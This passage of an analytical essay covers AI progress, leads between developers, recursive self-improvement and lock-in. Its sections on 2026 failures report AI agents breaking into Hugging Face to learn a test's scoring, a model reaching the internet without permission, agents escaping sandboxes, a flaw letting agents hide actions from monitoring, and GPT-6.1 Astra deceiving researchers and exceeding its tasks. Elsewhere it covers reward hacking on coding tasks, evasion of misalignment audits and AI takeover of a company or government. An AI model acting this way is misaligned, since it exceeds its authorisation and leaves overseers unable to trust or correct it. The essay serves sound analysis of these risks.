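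The policy has since changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which effectively stopped sales, and that summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it said it would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 applications case by case, while China's government discouraged its companies from relying on American chips.

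Both sides of the debate cite DeepSeek. The company reported that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, used 2,048 H800s and cost about $5.6 million. Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters replied that the figure left out earlier research, that DeepSeek had used chips the first rules still allowed, and that its founder had named chip supply as his main problem. Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese engineers towards more efficient methods. The effects were still visible in July 2026, when Kimi ran several of its comparisons on H20s instead of the standard H100s.

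A government can repeal export controls in a day, so they are not locked in. China's effort to build its own chip industry may outlast them, but it began before the 2022 controls, and nobody knows how much of it they caused.

### Rating the candidates

The ratings in the first column below are based mostly on documented choices or competing projects. The ratings of cause are all judgements because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Most ratings of duration are also judgements. The exceptions are the quick correction of the scaling laws and the permanence of a public release.

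| Candidate | Was another course open? | Could a modest cause have tipped it? | Does the difference last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models before game-playing agents | Yes | Partly: the order more than the result | Probably, for alignment |
| Transformer | Yes | Doubtful: related ideas already existed | Partly: hybrids are replacing some attention |
| Scaling laws | Yes | Doubtful for the discovery, more likely for OpenAI's bet | No for the 2020 error |
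| Human feedback and ChatGPT | Yes | Yes for the release date, doubtful for the method | Probably, through competition |
| Reasoning models | Yes | No: several companies were close | Probably |
| Readable or hidden reasoning | Yes, still open | Yes, while the advantage of hiding it is small | Unknown |
| Founding of OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Restructuring of OpenAI | Partly | Doubtful in 2019, yes in 2025 | Probably for 2019, unknown for 2025 |
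| Board crisis | Yes | Yes for the dismissal, doubtful for Altman's return | Partly |
| Open release of weights | Yes | Yes for single releases, doubtful for the practice | Yes for each released model |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Probably | Unknown: the rules keep changing |

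## Whether AI progress comes in jumps

People who expect a single decisive transition often expect AI capability to jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures jumps in years of progress. It extends the past trend, finds how far a new advance rises above it, and divides that gap by the earlier yearly rate of progress. For example, if a capability index rises 15 points a year, a model that scores 5 points above the trend is a jump of four months. AI Impacts calls a substantial jump a discontinuity and gives the example of computer chess, which in 2007 gained a little more than five years of progress at once.

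Whether AI progress appears to jump depends on which curve people extend. Suppose the longest task AI systems can complete grows from 2 hours to 4 and then to 8, at intervals of four months. Someone who expected it to keep doubling sees no jump, but someone who extended a straight line from the first two points expected 6 hours, and sees the extra 2 as a jump equal to four months of progress at the earlier rate. Indices of AI capability have a similar problem. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of points on an index, so equal steps need not mean equal gains in ability.

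A jump raises the level of an index, whereas an acceleration makes its slope steeper. Here is how each would change an index that normally rises 15 points a year:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| One jump of 5 points in year 1 | 100 | 120 | 135 | 150 |
| Pace doubles once, after year 1 | 100 | 115 | 145 | 175 |
| Pace doubles every year | 100 | 115 | 145 | 205 |

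After a single jump, progress continues at the old rate, so the lead over the old trend stays at four months. If the pace doubles, the lead keeps growing, to one year by year 2 and two years by year 3. A feedback loop that doubles the pace every year produces the same lead as a single doubling until year 2, so a forecaster who has seen only one year of faster progress can't tell the two apart.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

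*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes a search by AI Impacts for jumps in 37 technological trends. Ten events each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate all at once, and five more brought at least a decade's worth. One of the largest jumps came from the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, which AI Impacts put 2,085 years ahead of the trend in how fast a short message could cross the ocean.

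In several of the ten cases, a different kind of technology took over an old task. The telegraph carried messages that had gone by ship, and nuclear weapons did the work of chemical explosives. In others, somebody paid for something far larger than anything like it before, such as the steamship *Great Eastern*. The jumps look enormous partly because earlier progress was slow. If ships had cut one day from the crossing every hundred years, an invention that saved ten days would count as a thousand-year jump.

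AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of them contained a jump of at least ten years, and fifteen contained one of at least a century. In total, 63 events produced 88 jumps of ten years or more, but only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that the researchers also judged to be a clear break with the past.

AI Impacts mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain a jump, so these totals don't measure how often technologies jump. AI Impacts (2015) suggests using them as a loose upper bound, and warns that the data probably contain many minor errors. The totals also depend on the curve used to project earlier growth. The study found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 by treating earlier growth as linear or exponential. A curve that steepened faster could have predicted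 some of them.

AI Impacts concluded that large jumps are rare, and it wasn't convinced that AGI would be an exception. One argument for an exception is that a fairly small evolutionary change separates people from other apes, so a small change to an AI system might have a similarly large effect. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people are unusually good at, and that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Another argument is that a developer who has built one AGI can quickly run a huge number of copies. But those copies would normally replace copies of a slightly worse system, just as a new audio player replaces an older one on people's computers.

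### The record in AI

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. This change roughly coincided with the release of reasoning models. Epoch has found that reasoning models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since the first one came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

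Epoch AI also fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and two straight lines with different slopes predicted those three best. One acceleration followed by steady progress would produce this pattern.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are closer to four months. Epoch AI dates this acceleration to October 2024.

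*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply a small budget by ten much more easily than a large one. METR's tasks can no longer show whether the pace has slowed. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, so the model could have been on trend or far ahead of it.

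The steepest rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to discover, and all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the best AI model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software. But Astra's score on Epoch's index was only slightly higher than expected. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 14 points a year the best model thirteen months later should have scored about 165. Astra scored 167, less than two months ahead of that pace.

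On long tasks, ordinary progress can produce a large jump in the success rate. Suppose a game takes 20 moves and one mistake loses it. A model that gets each move right 77% of the time wins about 0.5% of games, and one that is right 97.7% of the time wins about 63%. ARC-AGI-3's scoring is more complicated, but it also rewards many good moves in a row.

Test designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test often start near zero, with no earlier trend for comparison. AI Impacts treats a measure's first step from zero separately, because otherwise the first scooter of any new brand would count as an infinitely large jump. Scores also depend on the software around a model. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

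A model can even jump on one measure and barely improve on a closely related one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model set a record on METR's tests, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so a firm that needed reliable results would have noticed little change.

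Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate for a jump on a broad index. Anthropic reported that it scored about 5.8 points above the trend on AECI, the company's own version of Epoch's index. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the same trend line, which suggested that Mythos Preview was unusually strong and that the trend had not changed.

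Nothing in this record comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. But that is a demanding standard for a technology that moves this fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points on Epoch's index, and the entire rise from GPT-4 to Astra was about 41. Even a one-year jump could be very dangerous if it took AI beyond human control.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

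An intelligence explosion wouldn't have to begin with a jump. As AI Impacts notes, each step in a feedback loop might be only a little faster than the last, even if the result looked like a discontinuity to people living through it. It adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else.

Whether AI progress would speed up once AI systems do the research depends largely on how fast "recalcitrance" rises, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more capable. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that doubling their capability doubles the work they do in a month, and that the first doubling takes 6 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 4.5 months and the third less than 3.5. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 9 months and the third 13.5. In this example,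 progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows less than twofold.

Forethought examines two further obstacles: a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and each new system may take months to train. It thinks more efficient experiments and training runs could keep an explosion going anyway. Research could also accelerate greatly before it is fully automated, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing.

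Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI is doing more of the company's research. In September 2026 it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although its own models made these ratings. It had also reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this increase that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

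Anthropic had set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It then let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

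The estimate was 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step at Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress, could explain the public models alone but not the full set that includes the unreleased ones.

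Anthropic's August statement now looks too cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in its share-offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she thinks it already has.

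METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which weakens Hyperdimensional's objection about Anthropic's spending. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is measurement error. This could also help explain why Epoch's line, based on the best public models from any company, still looks straight.

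The data that Anthropic removed from the public report included most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give other developers a road map, and promised a report with the company's own analysis. For now, the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment of how much of the speedup is due to AI.

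If METR is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra points out that capability grows through both larger training runs and better methods. If each normally contributes half the growth and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model, tripling their rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner.

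Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, where they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double their estimate a few months before. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) had already warned that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

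Cotra says that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, because faster research would produce better AI researchers. But in her model, doubling the pace again, to four times the original, would require methods to improve seven times as fast and research labour to reach 49 times its original level. AI would have to speed researchers up more than fivefold again, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Reaching that point would take about ten months if the speed-up doubled every four months, but if the speed-up levelled off, the pace of progress would too.

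### What would show that an explosion had begun

The strongest sign that AI progress is accelerating would be several doublings of capability in a row, each taking less time than the one before. A curve that kept bending upwards would predict new scores better than Epoch AI's straight lines. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting rapid accelerations looks for a single break, while a real acceleration might be more continuous. The data would have to include unreleased models, and the tests would have to be hard enough for those models.

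Researchers would also need to rule out other causes. A controlled experiment could compare the same researchers working with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise. Without one, combined figures can mislead. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

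The time between generations of models is also worth watching, since Ord showed how strongly it limits an explosion. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Training runs can overlap, so this doesn't prove that each model helped to build the next. A company can also lengthen the interval on purpose. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. The article objects that nobody outside the company can check either promise. If Anthropic keeps them, slower progress in 2027 might result from the delays, which would make it weak evidence about whether a feedback loop was possible.

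*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes several tests for a break with the past, including whether simple scaling models stop predicting performance, whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and whether shortages of computing power, energy and data no longer limit AI. In late 2026, Epoch's trend still fit the public AI models well, and people still directed Anthropic's research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the study.

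### Smooth progress with sudden effects

The effects of AI could jump even if its capabilities never do. Suppose an AI system does a job as well as a person, and its cost starts at four times the wage and halves every year. Employers have little reason to switch in the first two years. After three years the system costs half as much as a worker, and all of them have the same reason to switch, though some may take much longer to reorganise. Similarly, a model that gets steadily better at finding software flaws might do little damage until it can break into a program that thousands of hospitals use.

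Companies can also make smooth progress look like a jump to the public by delaying the release of their models. Tech Trenches reports that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. If capability rises 15 points a year, a four-month delay means the public sees 5 points of progress at once.

AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage, or one all-important deployment, arguably requires a large discontinuity. But Bostrom's argument about leads requires only very fast progress, which could still be smooth.

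A large jump may also have modest effects at first. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe large gains from reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. They found the effects on society harder to evaluate, partly because people need time to fit AI into their work. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was thousands of years ahead of the trend, but it failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866.

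## Whether a lead can become decisive and mistakes can be undone

Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one developer could take control of the world even if AI progress is fast but smooth. Many people conclude that no developer could, because the leader's rivals should always be close behind it when progress is smooth.

He started from Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all its rivals, so the great powers kept one another in check. But if progress runs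 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI company could preserve one by keeping its discoveries secret. Britain had tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Secrets are much easier to keep within a company than within an economy, and Kokotajlo saw no reason for leaks to become ten times as frequent because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Assuming Christiano's forecast was right, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

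Rivals could respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo argued that this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition could itself gain a decisive advantage. But it would matter a great deal to everyone else whether the winner was one company or an alliance of twenty governments.

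### A simple model of leads

Suppose that a developer reaches some threshold, such as fully automated AI research, L months before its nearest rival, and that its research then runs m times as fast as before. By the time the rival reaches the threshold, the leader has made this much progress, measured in months at the old pace:

m × L

With a tenfold speed-up, a three-month lead becomes equivalent to 30 months of progress at the earlier pace. If half of the new work leaks to the rival, the lead is equivalent to 15 months. For comparison, 30 months before GPT-6 Astra came out, the first reasoning model was still half a year from release.

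The result depends heavily on m. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was a speed-up of about two. At that rate a three-month lead becomes six months, or three again if half leaks. Leaks would probably also help the rival reach the threshold sooner, an effect the model doesn't include.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained a serious mistake he had found in his own earlier argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, when developers rely entirely on their own ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps both developers equally,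 the lead in time shrinks greatly.

If a developer has a year's worth of unpublished ideas and public research then makes everyone ten times as fast, a rival can catch up in little more than a month. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a period of such rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The lead therefore grows by a factor of m only if the rival can't share the speed-up. Even then, the rival speeds up too once it reaches the threshold. The leader stays ahead by 30 months of progress at the old pace, but the rival reaches each capability only three months after the leader. A decisive move would have to work within those three months, or exploit a capability gap that the rival never closes.

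Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a decisive lead. He expected the company to gain control of the US government from within, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, rather than by going to war with it. He thought its own AI systems would probably have taken over the company by then.

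### How large the leads are

Scores on Epoch AI's capability index give a rough idea of L. At the end of April 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. With scores rising 14 points a year, OpenAI was a little over two months ahead of Google and between three and four months ahead of Meta. The margins of error overlap, so even the order of the companies is uncertain.

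Open models were further behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, or about 7 points. The lag in months depends on the method, since 8 points at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. It also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones, though testers who run open models through outside services may get worse results than the models can produce.

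All these comparisons use released models, but Kokotajlo's argument is about leads between companies' internal models. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly held Mythos back for four months. Outsiders can't measure these internal leads, but employees may have some idea of them.

Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian article from August 2026, describes two show-of-hands votes that Kokotajlo took with an audience of about a hundred people, about 40% of whom worked at frontier AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of that lead.

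The audience was not a representative sample, and people can see how others vote in a show of hands. But three months is close to the gaps between released models. With m = 10, a company that spent one of its three months on safety would cut its eventual lead from 30 months of old-pace progress to 20. The company may find that hard to accept, especially if it believes its rival would be less careful.

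### From better models to control

A lead in AI research isn't automatically a lead in weapons or industry. Suppose a drone factory takes 18 months to build. A developer that has a good design three months before its rival can start building three months earlier, but doing research ten times as fast doesn't lengthen that head start. Robots might build the factory faster, but the robots have to be built first. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argues along these lines that a lead in software becomes a strategic threat only when it produces some capability outside software.

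In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses how a lead in AI could give a country economic and military power. If AI can do most jobs, economic power will depend largely on how much AI a country can run at once. The country with the most chips might then outproduce one with a slightly better model. Military dominance could come from drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons or a decisive cyberattack.

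A cyberattack needs very little physical production, unlike drones, which need factories. But it would still have to disable an opponent's means of retaliation, which for a nuclear power may include submarines at sea. A lead of a few months seems most likely to be decisive when the leader has to build the least, as in a cyberattack or the kind of takeover from within that Kokotajlo described. It seems much less likely to let one country defeat all the others in a conventional war.

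### The failures of 2026

Even without a decisive lead, a developer could make an irreversible mistake. Several failures in 2026 gave some evidence about how well companies notice and correct mistakes.

In an attack from 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

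In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It restarted its largest planned run at the end of the month. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused again. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some of them succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, cut off internet access, and resumed training on 1 October.

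By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

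OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, with stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

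The replacement is also more capable. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "high" risk level for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI. It is also at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. The company replaced a faulty model in about seven weeks, but the replacement has more dangerous capabilities, and outsiders have little evidence about whether the original fault is gone.

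Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which test versions of its models accessed other organisations' systems. In August it said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, and in November Amodei announced a delay to its next large training run. But in February it had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception could apply most of the time when the top companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic's later pauses show that it will still stop voluntarily for a while, but a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the old pledge might have required.

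### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump called it "morally binding".

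The government has other options. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. The task force's report is due in early February 2027.

On 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder for them to tell whether the auditor can stop a release.

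### How far these failures resemble a critical one

People kept control throughout these incidents and could stop the training runs, withhold a model and repair the software. They would lose that ability if the first critical try failed. Yudkowsky's objection to survivable tests therefore applies to these incidents, which are weak evidence about how a system capable of taking over would behave.

The July and September incidents are better evidence about the people and institutions. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to identify its own agents as the likely cause, and Hugging Face had made the attack public before then. If research were running ten times as fast, nine days would be enough for three months of progress at the old pace. The September incident also came after OpenAI had spent a month working on stronger controls, so its first corrections were incomplete. But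 the September incident seems to have been much smaller, and the company stopped it sooner.

The July attack resembles the failures that Carlsmith worries about in that hundreds of agents acted together without authorisation. But the agents apparently had no plan to seize power, and they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what they did, though more capable agents with worse aims might leave less.

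### The case for catching mistakes

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues in detail that developers can get through the early stages of this transition by trial and error. Developers would train a model as well as they can, then use many methods to audit it for misalignment, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passed, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

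The proposal depends on two hypotheses about early AGI systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert. The first is that the process will usually produce a model without warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and the second is that such a model will very probably be aligned. The essay predicts that a misaligned system of this kind would have great difficulty hiding from half a dozen good checks at once, because it would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and internal states while recognising which opportunities to misbehave were tests. The essay doesn't claim that developers will understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt will work. In a small example of the process, Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks, and reduced the problem by adjusting the training.

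Several checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of six checks misses 30% of misaligned models and their failures are independent, fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand will pass them all. But if one in twenty misaligned models is capable of a kind of deception that defeats all six checks, at least that share will pass.

Anthropic acknowledges that repeated attempts create another problem. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model and a 1% chance of producing a misaligned one that passes every check. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will end up with a misaligned one about 5% of the time. If only 2% of attempts produce an aligned model, this rises to 33%. So the harder alignment is, the less reassuring it is when a model passes the same checks. Each round of corrections may also favour models that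 are good at evading the checks. Anthropic thinks an excellent set of checks might stay reliable over thousands of rounds, while a developer with only two or three checks could run into trouble after a handful of rounds.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a fairly good example of internal tests catching a problem before release. The Hugging Face attack exposes a gap in this process, because the agents did the damage during a test. A developer that thinks of audits as the safe stage before deployment may give a model dangerous opportunities before knowing whether to trust it.

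The approach also takes time. Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to use about one month of its lead on safety, but OpenAI needed seven weeks to replace GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic acknowledges in its essay that if alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, the plan will work only if competition and regulation give developers the time they need.

According to the essay, both hypotheses are likely to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people. Existing alignment methods may stop working, and a system might get past the checks in ways no human tester would think of. Anthropic hopes that by then trustworthy early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore doesn't rule out a first critical try, though Anthropic is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about how prepared people will be for it.

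### Whether AI could make a choice permanent

A mistake can also become permanent because the people or systems in power protect it. No past regime has managed this indefinitely, partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove this limit. William MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

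Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world after AGI is developed and wants to preserve a particular constitution. It could train an AGI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and make sure every military and police robot obeys. It could store copies of the system in many places, so no single disaster would destroy it. As the working copies learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they were still faithful. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever somebody disputes the meaning of the US Constitution.

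He describes other ways power could last. A ruler might live indefinitely, or copy himself. If Stalin could have copied himself in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with versions of himself. A regime could also design its future citizens, human or artificial, to approve of it, and then it wouldn't need to watch them. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics.

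None of this necessarily requires a single world power. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. MacAskill thinks this is plausible once people settle other star systems, and whoever claimed the most stars at the start might then keep them forever. The small leads of 2026 therefore make one route to permanence less likely, but the others remain possible.

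Finnveden and his colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply. The world can keep changing afterwards. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look completely different in a thousand years, but the outcome could still depend on which country had won.

MacAskill argues that a regime could start with only a temporary hold on power. If its leaders are secure for 10 years, they can use the time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. With a constant 10% risk in each period, a regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, its chance of never losing power is about 81%.

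If this is right, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have passed some of their values on to the very distant future, if the country they created wins the race to superintelligence. An event in 1787 would then have more temporal leverage than anything Capoccia and Kelemen considered.

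### Objections to permanence

The oldest objection is that the effects of any choice eventually fade. Societies have always changed, so a regime that looks permanent may only be unusually long-lived. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles somewhere. He expects the main causes of change to weaken as rulers stop dying, forecasts improve and inventors run out of major technologies to discover. But nobody knows whether such discoveries will run out, and he acknowledges that every past advantage for defenders, such as castles and trenches, was temporary.

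The scheme also depends on aligning an AGI system extremely well. For thousands of years, the system would have to apply a constitution to situations its drafters never imagined. Reloading the original system would help if later copies drifted from it, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that some choices may have extremely persistent effects, but objects that MacAskill hasn't shown that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. Narrowing the range of possible futures might leave their average value much the same. This objection is strong against confident long-range planning but weaker against trying to avoid the worst cases, since most people could easily judge that a permanent dictatorship is worse than a world that can still change course.

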